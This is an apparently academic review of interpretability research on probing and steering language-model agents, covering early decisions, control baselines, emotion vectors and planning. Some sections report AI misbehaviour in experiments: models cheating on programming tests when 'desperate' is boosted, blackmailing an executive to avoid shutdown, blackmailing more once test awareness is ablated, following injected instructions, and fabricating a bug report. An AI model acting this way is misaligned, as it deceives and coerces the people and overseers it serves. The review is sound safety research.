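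- At positions before the reasoning had referred to any option letter, the probe still beat the constant guess by 0.402, so it wasn't copying a letter from the text.
- Repeating the most recently mentioned letter would have beaten the constant guess by only 0.175.

Han and colleagues couldn't establish why the order reverses, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed together. They tried to separate these by testing two models on both tasks with the same method. On DecisionDepth, the probes for M didn't train reliably for either model, so half of the comparison has no results. An exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU also favoured the final answer, by 0.356 at layer 19. If that result holds up, the model's weights alone can't explain the reversal, because the same model showed the opposite order on DecisionDepth.

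One possible reason is that a model can recall the answer to an exam question early but has to work through a chain of rules. Even on MMLU, a probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, was right only 26.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When an answer was planted at a tenth of full strength, the same probe found it 88.2 per cent of the time.

Their causal test pushed the hidden state in the direction that most increased the probe's preference for a different candidate. As a check, they did this at the point where the model writes its answer, where a working push should change the answer. None of the 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from the test.

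They then replaced the state just before one candidate's name with the state just before another's, taken from the same run. The model wrote the other name in 70.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent with no replacement. The mention and the decision may be separate, but the researchers hadn't set in advance how small a change in the answer would count as no effect. They also point out that the full state just before a word must carry whatever produces that word, so the high rate of changed names is close to what we would expect.

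### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a probe on labels that the model can't have learned, to find out how much the probe can learn without the model's help. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. In the *control task*, each distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it everywhere, so "kettle" might always count as a verb. A probe can do well on this only by memorising words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

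A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real labels and 71.2 per cent accurate on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3 and 92.8 per cent accurate, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the network could have learned almost any labelling of the words.

Selectivity also depends on the hidden states. Random labels are easier to learn from a layer that makes the current word easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) therefore questions whether success on a control task reflects the probe alone. Its own method was 74.5 per cent accurate on random labels, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

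Memorisation is less likely to mislead researchers when they test a probe on unseen cases. Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size to read a model's final answer before it had done any reasoning. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.300 to 0.959, but accuracy on unseen puzzles never exceeded 0.193, against a chance level of 0.176.

Regularities shared by the training cases and unseen cases do carry over. In a trajectory, the obvious one is the position of the step. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) trained a probe on an agent in ALFWorld, a household text game, to predict a quantity that drops steeply after the agent writes its plan. On unseen tasks, the probe explained 84.7 per cent of the variation, but the step number alone explained 57.5 per cent.

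*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to this problem. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought will recover the answer, which happens more often with states from early in the chain. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and states. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can therefore learn only which positions tend to succeed. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of these shuffled-label probes by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the real probes used information beyond position.

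### Prompt-only baselines

A control task can't rule out that a probe is picking up information from the prompt, because random labels remove the link between the prompt and the action. To test for this, researchers need a *prompt-only baseline*, a classifier given the same text as the model but none of its hidden states.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats two baselines. One always predicts the most common label. The other is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the question, weighted by TF-IDF so that rarer ones count more.

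*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to recognise flattering responses from a model's activations. For Gemma-3-12B, a TF-IDF classifier applied to the response text came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUROC, so the probe may have been detecting flattering language.

In other cases, the probe clearly picks up more than the wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to identify which capabilities a request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for the stronger text classifiers.

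If a probe predicts an agent's action better than a word-counting classifier does, this shows that the model has processed the text, but not that it has decided what to do. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence of an early decision, though the model may still have made one. For example, an agent that always clicks the cheaper kettle might choose as soon as it reads the prices, even though anyone could predict its choice from the page.

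Mendi and Bent applied several of these controls to their conversation assistant. Their probe barely beat a text classifier before the reasoning began, and the decision became readable only at the end. This result comes from comparing cases within the same family of conversations. Moments when the assistant should speak came from one kind of source material, and many of the silent moments came from ordinary background dialogue, so a probe trained on the mixture could score well by telling the two sources apart. They also chose the best layer using only the training data, since picking it by its test score would have inflated the result.

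The probe trained on the real labels identified the kind of help a conversation needed with an accuracy of 0.506. Guessing should give 0.20, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 0.29, which is a fairer baseline.

Mendi and Bent also found a likely case of copying. At the end of the reasoning, the hidden state matched the kind of help the model had named in its text better than the kind the conversation needed. This match largely disappeared when they probed the state before the reasoning, so it may only reflect what the model had written, and it doesn't establish that the written reason was the model's real one.

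### What survives of the early-commitment claim

The main result from Esakkiraja and colleagues easily passes two of these tests. They read the hidden state just before the first token of reasoning, when the model is about to start a sentence about the user's request, so the next word is not a tool name and there is no written conclusion to copy. The same is true of the result from Cox and colleagues, who probed the colon before the explanation.

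The near-perfect tool-call probes at the end of the reasoning are weaker evidence of a decision, because they could be detecting the conclusion in the text or the start of the tool call. The early answers that Boppana and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1 look like stronger evidence, because a similar probe on Qwen3-8B can decode a final answer before any option appears in the text.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the tool-call result, because the probes are linear and the researchers scored them on requests left out of training. A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang would still be useful, such as one that gives every list of tools a random label. If a probe could predict those labels for new requests, it would be recognising tool lists, and the tool-call probe might be doing the same.

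The prompt remains the main problem, because neither study includes a prompt-only baseline. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) adds to the doubt. It tested a detector of unnecessary tool calls in Qwen3-4B, one of the two models Esakkiraja and colleagues used. The detector's average precision, a score that rewards ranking the true cases first, was 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. If the early state held the model's actual choice, we might expect it to reveal unnecessary calls too. The low early score is consistent with the early state mostly reflecting whether a request looks like it needs a tool.

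### An experiment that would decide it

A probe could beat every baseline and still fail to predict much of the variation in the action. Suppose a model calls a tool in 90 per cent of reruns on half of the requests, and in 10 per cent of reruns on the other half. A probe that perfectly separates the two kinds of request has an AUROC of 0.90. But the request accounts for only 64 per cent of the variance in the action (0.4² / 0.25), and what happens after the model starts writing accounts for the rest. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) states this limit formally. When continuations from the same point can turn out differently, every predictor that uses only information from that point has some irreducible error.

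Researchers can measure how much is open by running the model many times from the same point. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) did this with agents that encounter a malicious instruction in the material they read and may or may not follow it. On banking tasks, 66 per cent of the variance in the outcome was fixed once the agent had read the instruction. The first 30 per cent of the reasoning fixed 36 per cent of what was left, which brought the total to

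0.66 + 0.34 × 0.36 ≈ 0.78

After 70 per cent of the reasoning, the total was 0.87. Two runs from the same point start with identical hidden states, so only the words the model happens to write can make them diverge. This is direct evidence that the reasoning settles part of the outcome.

An outcome can still become fixed very early. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) took prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and resampled the rest of the reasoning after each sentence. In many cases, the outcome was nearly fixed after the first sentence, though in GPT-OSS-20B it became fixed more gradually.

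Reruns can't explain the part that is fixed from the start. The model may have settled on the action, or it may reliably write reasoning that leads there. To separate these, one could take requests on which nearly every run ends in a tool call and patch the hidden state at the last prompt token alone, using a matched request that leads to a reply in words. The model would then reason freely. If it now replied in words, the researchers would have two pieces of reasoning for the same request, one written without the patch and one written with it. They would then cross them:

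| Hidden state at the last prompt token | Reasoning pasted in | If the early state settles the action | If the reasoning produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | written without the patch | reply in words | tool call |
| Original | written with the patch | tool call | reply in words |

A mixed result would show how much the patch and the pasted reasoning each contribute. The test is informative only if the patch changes the action when the model reasons freely. Han and colleagues' steering experiment failed this kind of check. The pasted reasoning should also stop before it states what the model will do, or the model could copy that statement.

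## Whether internal concepts drive what an agent does

Patching the last prompt token could show that the early state determines a tool call, but not which part of that state is responsible. People usually explain an agent's choice with a concept such as risk-taking, desperation, intent to deceive, or awareness of being tested. Researchers can often find a direction in the hidden state that tracks such a concept. If the concept drives the agent, changing the state along that direction should change the action.

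Suppose researchers find a direction in the kettle agent's hidden state that is strong on pages about discounts, and name it "thrift". When they add it during a run, the agent clicks the cheaper kettle more often. Several checks would make this convincing:

- *Measure the action.* The researchers should count clicks, because steering may only make the agent write more about saving money.
- *Vary the dose.* If clicks on B rise from 50 per cent to 57, 68 and 81 per cent at three increasing strengths, the direction has a graded effect. A sudden jump at one high strength could mean that the model has stopped working properly.
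- *Try other directions of the same length.* These should include directions for unrelated concepts and random directions, which changed many answers in the experiments by Cox and colleagues.
- *Check general ability.* An agent that can no longer read a listing may click B because it has missed the reasons not to.

The earlier experiments that steered tool calls and decoded values meet some of these standards. But in those experiments the researchers steered towards an action or its value, whereas "thrift" is an interpretation of why the agent acts, so using that label also requires evidence that it is accurate.

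### Risk in a lottery

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a choice between 50 game tokens for certain and a 50% chance of winning a prize. They ran 40 agents at each prize size, from 10 to 180 tokens. The gamble pays half the prize on average, so an agent indifferent to risk would switch to it at a prize of 100. Unsteered agents switched at about 125, which is mildly cautious.

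The researchers tried to make the agents bolder in three ways. One was to write a taste for risk into the prompt.

Another study used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Goodfire had trained the autoencoder and used Claude to label each feature from the text that activates it. The researchers boosted two features, labelled "Willing to take risks or make sacrifices for a goal" and "Executing potentially risky operations that require caution".

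A probe trained on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted the agent's choice with 82 per cent accuracy on unseen trials of the preference tasks. The probe's direction was also added to the model's activations with strength λ.

| Intervention | Prize at which agents switch to the gamble |
|---|---|
| None | about 125 |
| Prompt: "slightly" risk-taking | 20–25 |
| Two features, weaker push | about 75 |
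| Two features, stronger push | 65–70 |
| Probe direction | about 30 to 200, depending on λ |

The researchers searched for the λ that would produce each target switching point, and missed the target by only about 2 tokens on average. This is a clear dose response. At the low end of the range, however, the direction must be doing something other than making the agent bolder. No appetite for risk would justify choosing an even chance of winning 30 tokens over 50 tokens for certain, because even the winner gets less.

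The direction may simply favour the answer "Risky Option", because its training labels record whether the agent chose the gamble. It may also encode the size of the prize, since unsteered agents gamble mainly when the prize is large. Boosting the two features kept the switching point above 50, where a taste for risk could explain the choice. The paper does not report steering with random directions or testing general ability, such as whether a steered agent can still tell which of two sums is larger.

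The label is even less certain in the paper's other game, where a proposer divides 100 tokens and the agent accepts or rejects its share. If the agent rejects the offer, both get nothing. Fan and colleagues count acceptance as altruism. But an agent that cares only about its own tokens would accept any offer above zero, so steering that makes it accept smaller offers could be making it more selfish. A game in which the agent has to give up tokens to be generous would distinguish altruism from selfishness.

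Labels were also a poor guide to what happened when the researchers boosted three features related to creativity. The average rating of the model's ideas for using a brick fell by 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, whereas asking the model to reason first raised it by 1.52 points. A feature's label describes the text that activates it, and boosting the feature does not necessarily produce more text of that kind.

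### Emotions

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) derives emotion vectors from the hidden states of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, without training on the model's choices. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate". An emotion's vector is the average hidden state over its stories minus the average over all emotions. The researchers also removed directions along which hidden states vary strongly in emotionally neutral text.

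They then asked the model to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74.

To test whether the vectors affected the model's choices, researchers added one at the tokens that named half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would now choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

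Across 35 emotions, the vectors that best predicted preferences without steering also changed preferences most when used for steering (a correlation of 0.85). This links the effects of steering to ordinary behaviour, but the 35 results aren't independent. The vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, so a single direction representing "good" could produce much of the pattern. The steering was also strong, since the added vector was half as long as a typical hidden state.

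A model's preference between two described activities is only indirect evidence of how it would act as an agent. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's experiments, boosting the concept "desperate" made the model cheat more often on programming tests, and boosting "calm" made it cheat less. In some of the runs with "desperate" boosted, the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical.

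Smaller studies of open models found similar effects. In *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat*, an independent researcher steered Gemma-2-2B with a direction for calm and confidence, and the rate of cheating ranged from 4 to 44 per cent. The researcher estimates that the model used to judge cheating added about 15 percentage points of noise. Steering with a direction for whether the agent has authorisation also changed the rate, by 18 points when the direction was extracted from one set of stories and 32 points when it was extracted from another. But suppressing the probe that predicted cheating didn't reduce cheating.

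*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* found a similar mismatch in Gemma 3 12B. In a scenario where the model faces shutdown, it blackmails an executive in about two-thirds of runs from the same prompt. Steering along a direction that predicts whether the model will blackmail had little effect, but steering along a "desperate versus calm" direction changed how often it did.

Researchers also disagree about whether to call these directions emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's representations only modulate its output. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and make no claim that the model feels anything. They also found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current stretch of text, not a lasting mood of the assistant. A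 supervisor who detects the "desperate" vector at one step may therefore be detecting only that the text describes a desperate customer.

### Concepts the model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* relies less on labelled examples to look for concepts. For every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction that makes the model more likely to output it, now or later.

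The method, called the *Jacobian lens*, starts by measuring how a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t would change the final layer at the same token and later ones. It averages this over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the final layer into word scores gives one direction per word. Averaging over prompts matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to output "spider" with the word's role in that particular sentence.

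The *J-space* is the set of hidden states that one can build by adding a small number of these word directions (typically no more than 25) with positive weights. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it holds meaningful content from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the output.

The main intervention swaps two concepts. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in its J-space although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Suppose the hidden state has a coordinate of 3 along the spider direction and 0.5 along the ant direction. The swap exchanges them:

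h′ = h − 2.5·v_spider + 2.5·v_ant

Everything else in the hidden state stays the same, and the model now answers 6. Across 50 questions of this type with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5.

The researchers also built directions for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 cases, although it accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the concept's J-space coordinates fixed. The remainder is a strong control because both parts come from a direction for the same concept.

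In one example close to an agent's decision, the prompt contains a history of choices between A and B that ends in A, and a statement that the last outcome made the model happy or sad. Words for repeating the choice appear in the J-space in the happy version, and words for switching appear in the sad one. Swapping these two sets of words in the J-space reverses the model's next choice in both versions.

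A concept can also be about as readable in one task as in another but affect the model's output in only some of them. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal state. The model then said the passage was in French when asked its language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had been readable at similar rates in all of these tasks. Similarly, changing a thrift direction might change how the kettle agent explains its click without changing what it clicks.

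To test general ability, the researchers removed, or *ablated*, the ten most active word directions from the hidden state at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on the questions with an unspoken step fell to near zero under the heaviest ablation. It also did much better on school maths problems when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, which fits the idea that written reasoning acts as working memory.

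### Awareness of being tested

The same paper applies the method to Sonnet 4.5 acting as an agent with access to a company's email. The model learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Before the model writes anything, its J-space contains words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers asked whether the model was holding back because it recognised the scenario as artificial.

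The researchers removed the directions for 28 words and fragments, including "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", at every token in the relevant layers. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

| Measure | Unchanged | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

Ablating the model's representation of being tested changed how it acted, and because the ablation removed a concept, the effect can't be an artefact of amplifying one beyond its usual strength. A model that behaves well in a test might therefore behave worse when it believes the situation is real. But the model still declined to blackmail in 93 per cent of the ablated runs, often because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong, so awareness of the test was at most one of several restraints.

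The label "evaluation awareness" is open to question here too. "Fake" is on the list of words for evaluation awareness, but elsewhere the paper counts it as a sign of deception. It appears when Opus 4.6 invents a software bug and prepares to present it as a real discovery, and when Opus 4.5 recognises fabricated search results. Ablating "fake" and "fals" might therefore weaken the model's representation of dishonesty as well as its representation of being tested, and either change could make blackmail more likely. To separate the two, one could ablate "benchmark", "simulation" and "testing" separately from "fake" and "fals". If evaluation awareness is the cause, the first group should account for most of the effect, and ablating 28 equally active but unrelated words should leave the blackmail rate near zero.

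### Large pushes and ordinary behaviour

Steering along a direction can strongly affect what an agent does even if that direction explains little of its normal behaviour. Suppose that raising the value of a "desperate" direction by one unit adds 0.1 to the log-odds of cheating, and that this value stays between −1 and 1 in ordinary runs. If the agent cheats half the time when the value is 0, the rate ordinarily varies only between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent. Adding 20 units would raise it to 88 per cent. Researchers would see cheating increase smoothly with steering strength, and random directions might have no effect, but desperation would still account for hardly any of the agent's ordinary cheating.

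The lottery may be such a case. In unsteered runs, the most active features concerned comparing probabilities and choosing between options, and the risk feature that ranked first under steering was not among them. This gives little reason to think that the risk feature produced the agents' usual caution, although a feature outside the top ten can still matter. Suppressing a probe direction in Gemma-2-2B did not reduce cheating, which supports a similar conclusion, but that direction was not the emotion direction that had an effect when added.

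J-space swaps are a partial answer, because they exchange the strengths that the two concepts already have in the hidden state. In a test with countries, months, animals and numbers, ordinary swaps produced the matching answer in only 76 of 192 trials, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present initially. Even an ordinary swap can create an unusual combination, since the rest of the hidden state still describes a spider.

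Ablation shows more directly that a model relies on a concept, as in the blackmail experiment. In another experiment, researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections based on ethical principles. The model then behaved better in tasks without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Ablating these concepts largely undid the improvement, so they were affecting behaviour at the strength they had naturally acquired.

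But ablation can also move a concept outside its normal range. It sets the concept's coordinate to zero, a value the coordinate may never take in an ordinary run. If the "desperate" coordinate normally varies between 4 and 6, ablation changes it by at least 4, while ordinary variation changes it by at most 2.

A better test would start from a difference in unsteered behaviour. Suppose a programming agent cheats in 30 per cent of runs when it has almost run out of attempts and in 10 per cent when it has plenty left, and that "desperate" is higher in the first situation. The researchers would record its value at each token before the decision. They would then rerun the first situation with values taken from matched runs of the second, leaving the rest of the hidden state alone. If cheating fell to 18 per cent, the concept would carry

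(30 − 18) / (30 − 10) = 60 per cent

of the difference. Putting the higher values into runs with plenty of attempts left should raise cheating above 10 per cent.

Exchanging random directions that vary as much should have little effect, and the agent should still solve as many ordinary programming tasks as before. To test whether "desperate" is the right label, the researchers would repeat the exchange with neighbouring concepts such as "sad" and "urgent". If "urgent" accounted for the same 60 per cent, and exchanging "desperate" while holding "urgent" fixed had no effect, then urgency would better explain why the agent cheats.

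## How many steps ahead the internal state predicts

Most of the experiments so far concern a single choice, such as whether to call a tool. A supervisor would often like to predict further ahead. Predictions can have three horizons: the next action, a *plan* of several actions (for the kettle agent, opening B, going back and buying A), and the eventual outcome. A probe can do well at one horizon and badly at another. For example, an agent's next click may be obvious while the outcome is still uncertain, or it may be almost certain to succeed although nobody can tell which route it will take.

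### What counts as a plan

Even if a probe on the results page correctly predicts that the agent will buy A four steps later, the agent may not have a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, but the task needs no planning.

They count an internal representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce that word later (*forward planning*) and to write a context that prepares for it (*backward planning*). For the kettle agent, a representation of "buy A" would have to cause both the purchase and the earlier steps that make it possible, such as going back to the results page.

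They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", the model has to predict that the next word is "accountant". Only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest models always wrote "a". They also found features inside the models that represent the coming word. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five in cases where the models had failed made the models much better at it.

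Rhyming couplets require a plan that spans a whole line. The researchers suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for ordinary rhymes, so these features influence a word several tokens away. But the models didn't write the rest of the line to lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the second line's last word and steered the model towards the new rhyme again, it produced that rhyme about as often after the original second line as after the steered one.

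Earlier research found both kinds of planning in couplets by Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the limit may apply only to the smaller models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) suggests that where planning information forms depends on a model's size and architecture. Training may also matter, because in ordinary pre-training the model always continues from correct text, which penalizes it little for failing to prepare. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs creates more pressure to plan. If so, agents trained on their own trajectories might plan further ahead than these results imply.

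### Plans of several moves

*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) was an early search for multi-step plans in language models. The researchers fine-tuned two 7B models on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges coloured blocks one at a time. Using 400 six-step problems that the models had solved, they trained probes to predict which block each later step would involve. From the first step, a probe on Llama-2-7B predicted the block in the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51, compared with 0.17 for guessing among six colours. The accuracy rose as the sixth step came closer.

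This is weak evidence of a plan. The prompt shows both the starting and the final arrangement, and each test problem has only one optimal solution, so the prompt determines all six steps. A probe that detected which block ends up on top of a tower could often predict the last step. The test set contained only 80 cases, and 0.51 is the best score among the probes tried.

Men and colleagues also hid the colours in all earlier steps from the model, then restored one step at a time. Restoring the second step raised the probability of the correct block at the sixth step by 0.24. They interpret this as causal evidence of looking ahead, but a model without a plan would also need information about which blocks it had already moved.

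*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B as an agent that acts one step at a time to reach a goal on square grids with sides of 7 to 15 cells. The prompt showed the whole grid, including the walls. The researchers recorded the model's hidden states just before it started to reason and again just before it gave its move.

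A small neural network was first used to decode a map from the agent's hidden state. Given the hidden state and a cell's coordinates, it predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, and it was right for about 70 per cent of cells. On the 11×11 grids, where the network did best, a linear probe was right for only 39 per cent, so the network may have computed some of the map itself rather than read it from the hidden state. The decoded maps often showed the agent in several neighbouring cells and missed many walls, but the best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two cells off.

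The researchers then checked whether the agent's move followed a shortest route on the decoded map. It did in 82.5 per cent of cases, averaged over grid sizes, compared with 86.9 per cent on the true grid. The moves therefore fit the decoded map well, but someone with only the prompt and a route-finding program would have predicted them slightly better.

The decoded map could still help explain the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of effort to reach the goal. However, any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by accident. Repeating the comparison with equally inaccurate maps unrelated to the agent's hidden state could show how many.

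To look for a plan, the researchers trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once from its hidden states. The decoder couldn't use its prediction for one move to guess the next, so any pattern across the moves had to come from the hidden states. They measured *prefix accuracy*, the share of trajectories in which the first N predicted moves are all correct. For the first move alone, it was 41.5 per cent using hidden states from before the agent's reasoning and 66.5 per cent using those from after, against 25 per cent for guessing. The states from after the reasoning gave better predictions for up to four moves, but those from before did better from five moves on, with 7.3 per cent for five moves and 3.8 per cent for seven.

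After reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, as the researchers note elsewhere in the paper. The figure is only 66.5 per cent because the decoder fails to recover all of this information from the three tokens it reads, not because the next move is still uncertain.

At the longer horizon, 7.3 per cent looks impressive next to the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing five moves in a row. But moves in a grid aren't independent. The two accuracies are consistent with

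0.415 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 0.07

which means that once the decoder has the first move right, it gets each later one right about 65 per cent of the time. An agent that has started to move right along a corridor will usually keep going, so a rule that repeats the first move might do as well. The paths in this test were also only 4.9 moves long on average. Many had therefore ended before the point at which the earlier states became the better guide, and it is unclear how these paths count.

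The evidence for the shift during reasoning is stronger. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent after reasoning, while the next move became easier to decode. Okcu and colleagues found a similar loss of location information in the same model. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning turns a broad representation of the surroundings into a choice of the next move.

They couldn't show that the model uses the information the probes decode. They moved the agent or the goal in a copy of the grid and patched hidden states between the two versions. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change it, but doing so at the tokens that describe the grid amounts to replacing the grid.

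### Looking ahead within one stretch of reasoning

The internal state also appears to predict only a short way ahead within a single step. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to take the hidden state at any token of the written reasoning and predict the final answer, the total length of the reasoning, or one of the next eight tokens. The researchers used twelve question-answering tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7B model they had trained on those tasks.

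In one task, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence, and it counts through the sequence in writing. With one digit left to check, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 for both models, which is no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97 for the 7B model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. This is an extreme case, because a single unchecked digit can reverse the answer. But that digit was already in the prompt, and the models had evidently not used it yet.

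On general-knowledge questions, the probe found signs of the answer within the first few tokens. These early readings were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues describe them as a rough impression rather than the result of a plan. The exact wording was even harder to predict. For the 7B model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and less often after that.

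A probe can easily appear to predict later steps when it is using something simpler, and the predictions of reasoning length are probably an example. They were good on the counting task, probably because a longer question needs more counting, so the probe could rely on the question's length. They were poor on a task about paths through a network of points, where the length of the reasoning depends on the distance between two points and not on the length of the prompt.

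### Predicting eventual success

A probe might predict how a task will end without predicting any of the actions along the way. *From Actions to Understanding* attempts to predict outcomes in two text games. In ScienceWorld, the agent does simple science experiments and earns partial credit for completing parts of the task. In ALFWorld, the household game, it receives only a single reward at the end. The agent is Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on about 60 per cent of the available expert trajectories. The rest are used to label steps and train probes.

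The final reward doesn't show which steps helped, so the researchers estimate a reward for each one by averaging over sampled continuations, much as Luo and colleagues did for products in WebShop. Suppose the kettle agent has just opened B's page. In six of ten continuations, it goes back and buys A, for a reward of 1. In the other four, it buys B, for a reward of 0.5. The reward for this step is

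r = (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.8

To decide whether 0.8 counts as success, they use *conformal prediction*, a method that compares a new case with a set of earlier cases whose labels are known. It gives two numbers:

pₛ = (1 + successful earlier steps with a reward of r or less) / (1 + all successful earlier steps)

p_f = (1 + failed earlier steps with a reward of r or more) / (1 + all failed earlier steps)

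A low pₛ means r is unusually low for a successful step, and a low p_f means r is unusually high for a failed one. The step is labeled "success" if pₛ is at least 0.1 and p_f is below 0.1, and "failure" if the reverse is true. Suppose r is 0.8 and there are 19 earlier steps of each kind. If five of the successful steps have a reward of 0.8 or less, pₛ is 6/20 = 0.30. If no failed step has a reward of 0.8 or more, p_f is 1/20 = 0.05, and the label is "success". If three failed steps do, p_f is 4/20 = 0.20, and the step gets no label because both values are at least 0.1.

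The threshold of 0.1 guarantees that, on average, at most 10 per cent of successful steps get the label "failure" and at most 10 per cent of failed steps get the label "success". This holds only if the new steps come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, which is doubtful for unseen tasks. Even when it holds, most "failure" labels could be wrong if failures are rare. Among 190 successful steps and 10 failed ones, for example, up to 19 successes could get the label "failure".

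The researchers then train a separate linear probe for each layer at each step. Each probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the trajectory so far and predicts the step's label. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with ranges where the four reported layers differ.

| Step | ScienceWorld, seen tasks | ScienceWorld, unseen tasks | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 3 | 93–100 | 92 | 85–90 |
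| 5 | 100 | 94 | 65–85 |
| 7 | 83–92 | 73–80 | 60–80 |
| 8 | 91–100 | 75 | 75–90 |
| 10 | 100 | 50–100 | 75 |

Many of these figures seem to rest on very few cases. ScienceWorld has 360 seen and 165 unseen test tasks, but the percentages are consistent with far fewer labelled steps. On unseen tasks, the scores of 80 and 73 per cent at step 7 match 12 and 11 correct answers out of 15. The 75 per cent at step 8 matches three out of four, and the scores at step 10 match one out of two and two out of two. Multiples of these numbers would give the same percentages. In ALFWorld, all 36 reported accuracies are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests 20 cases per step.

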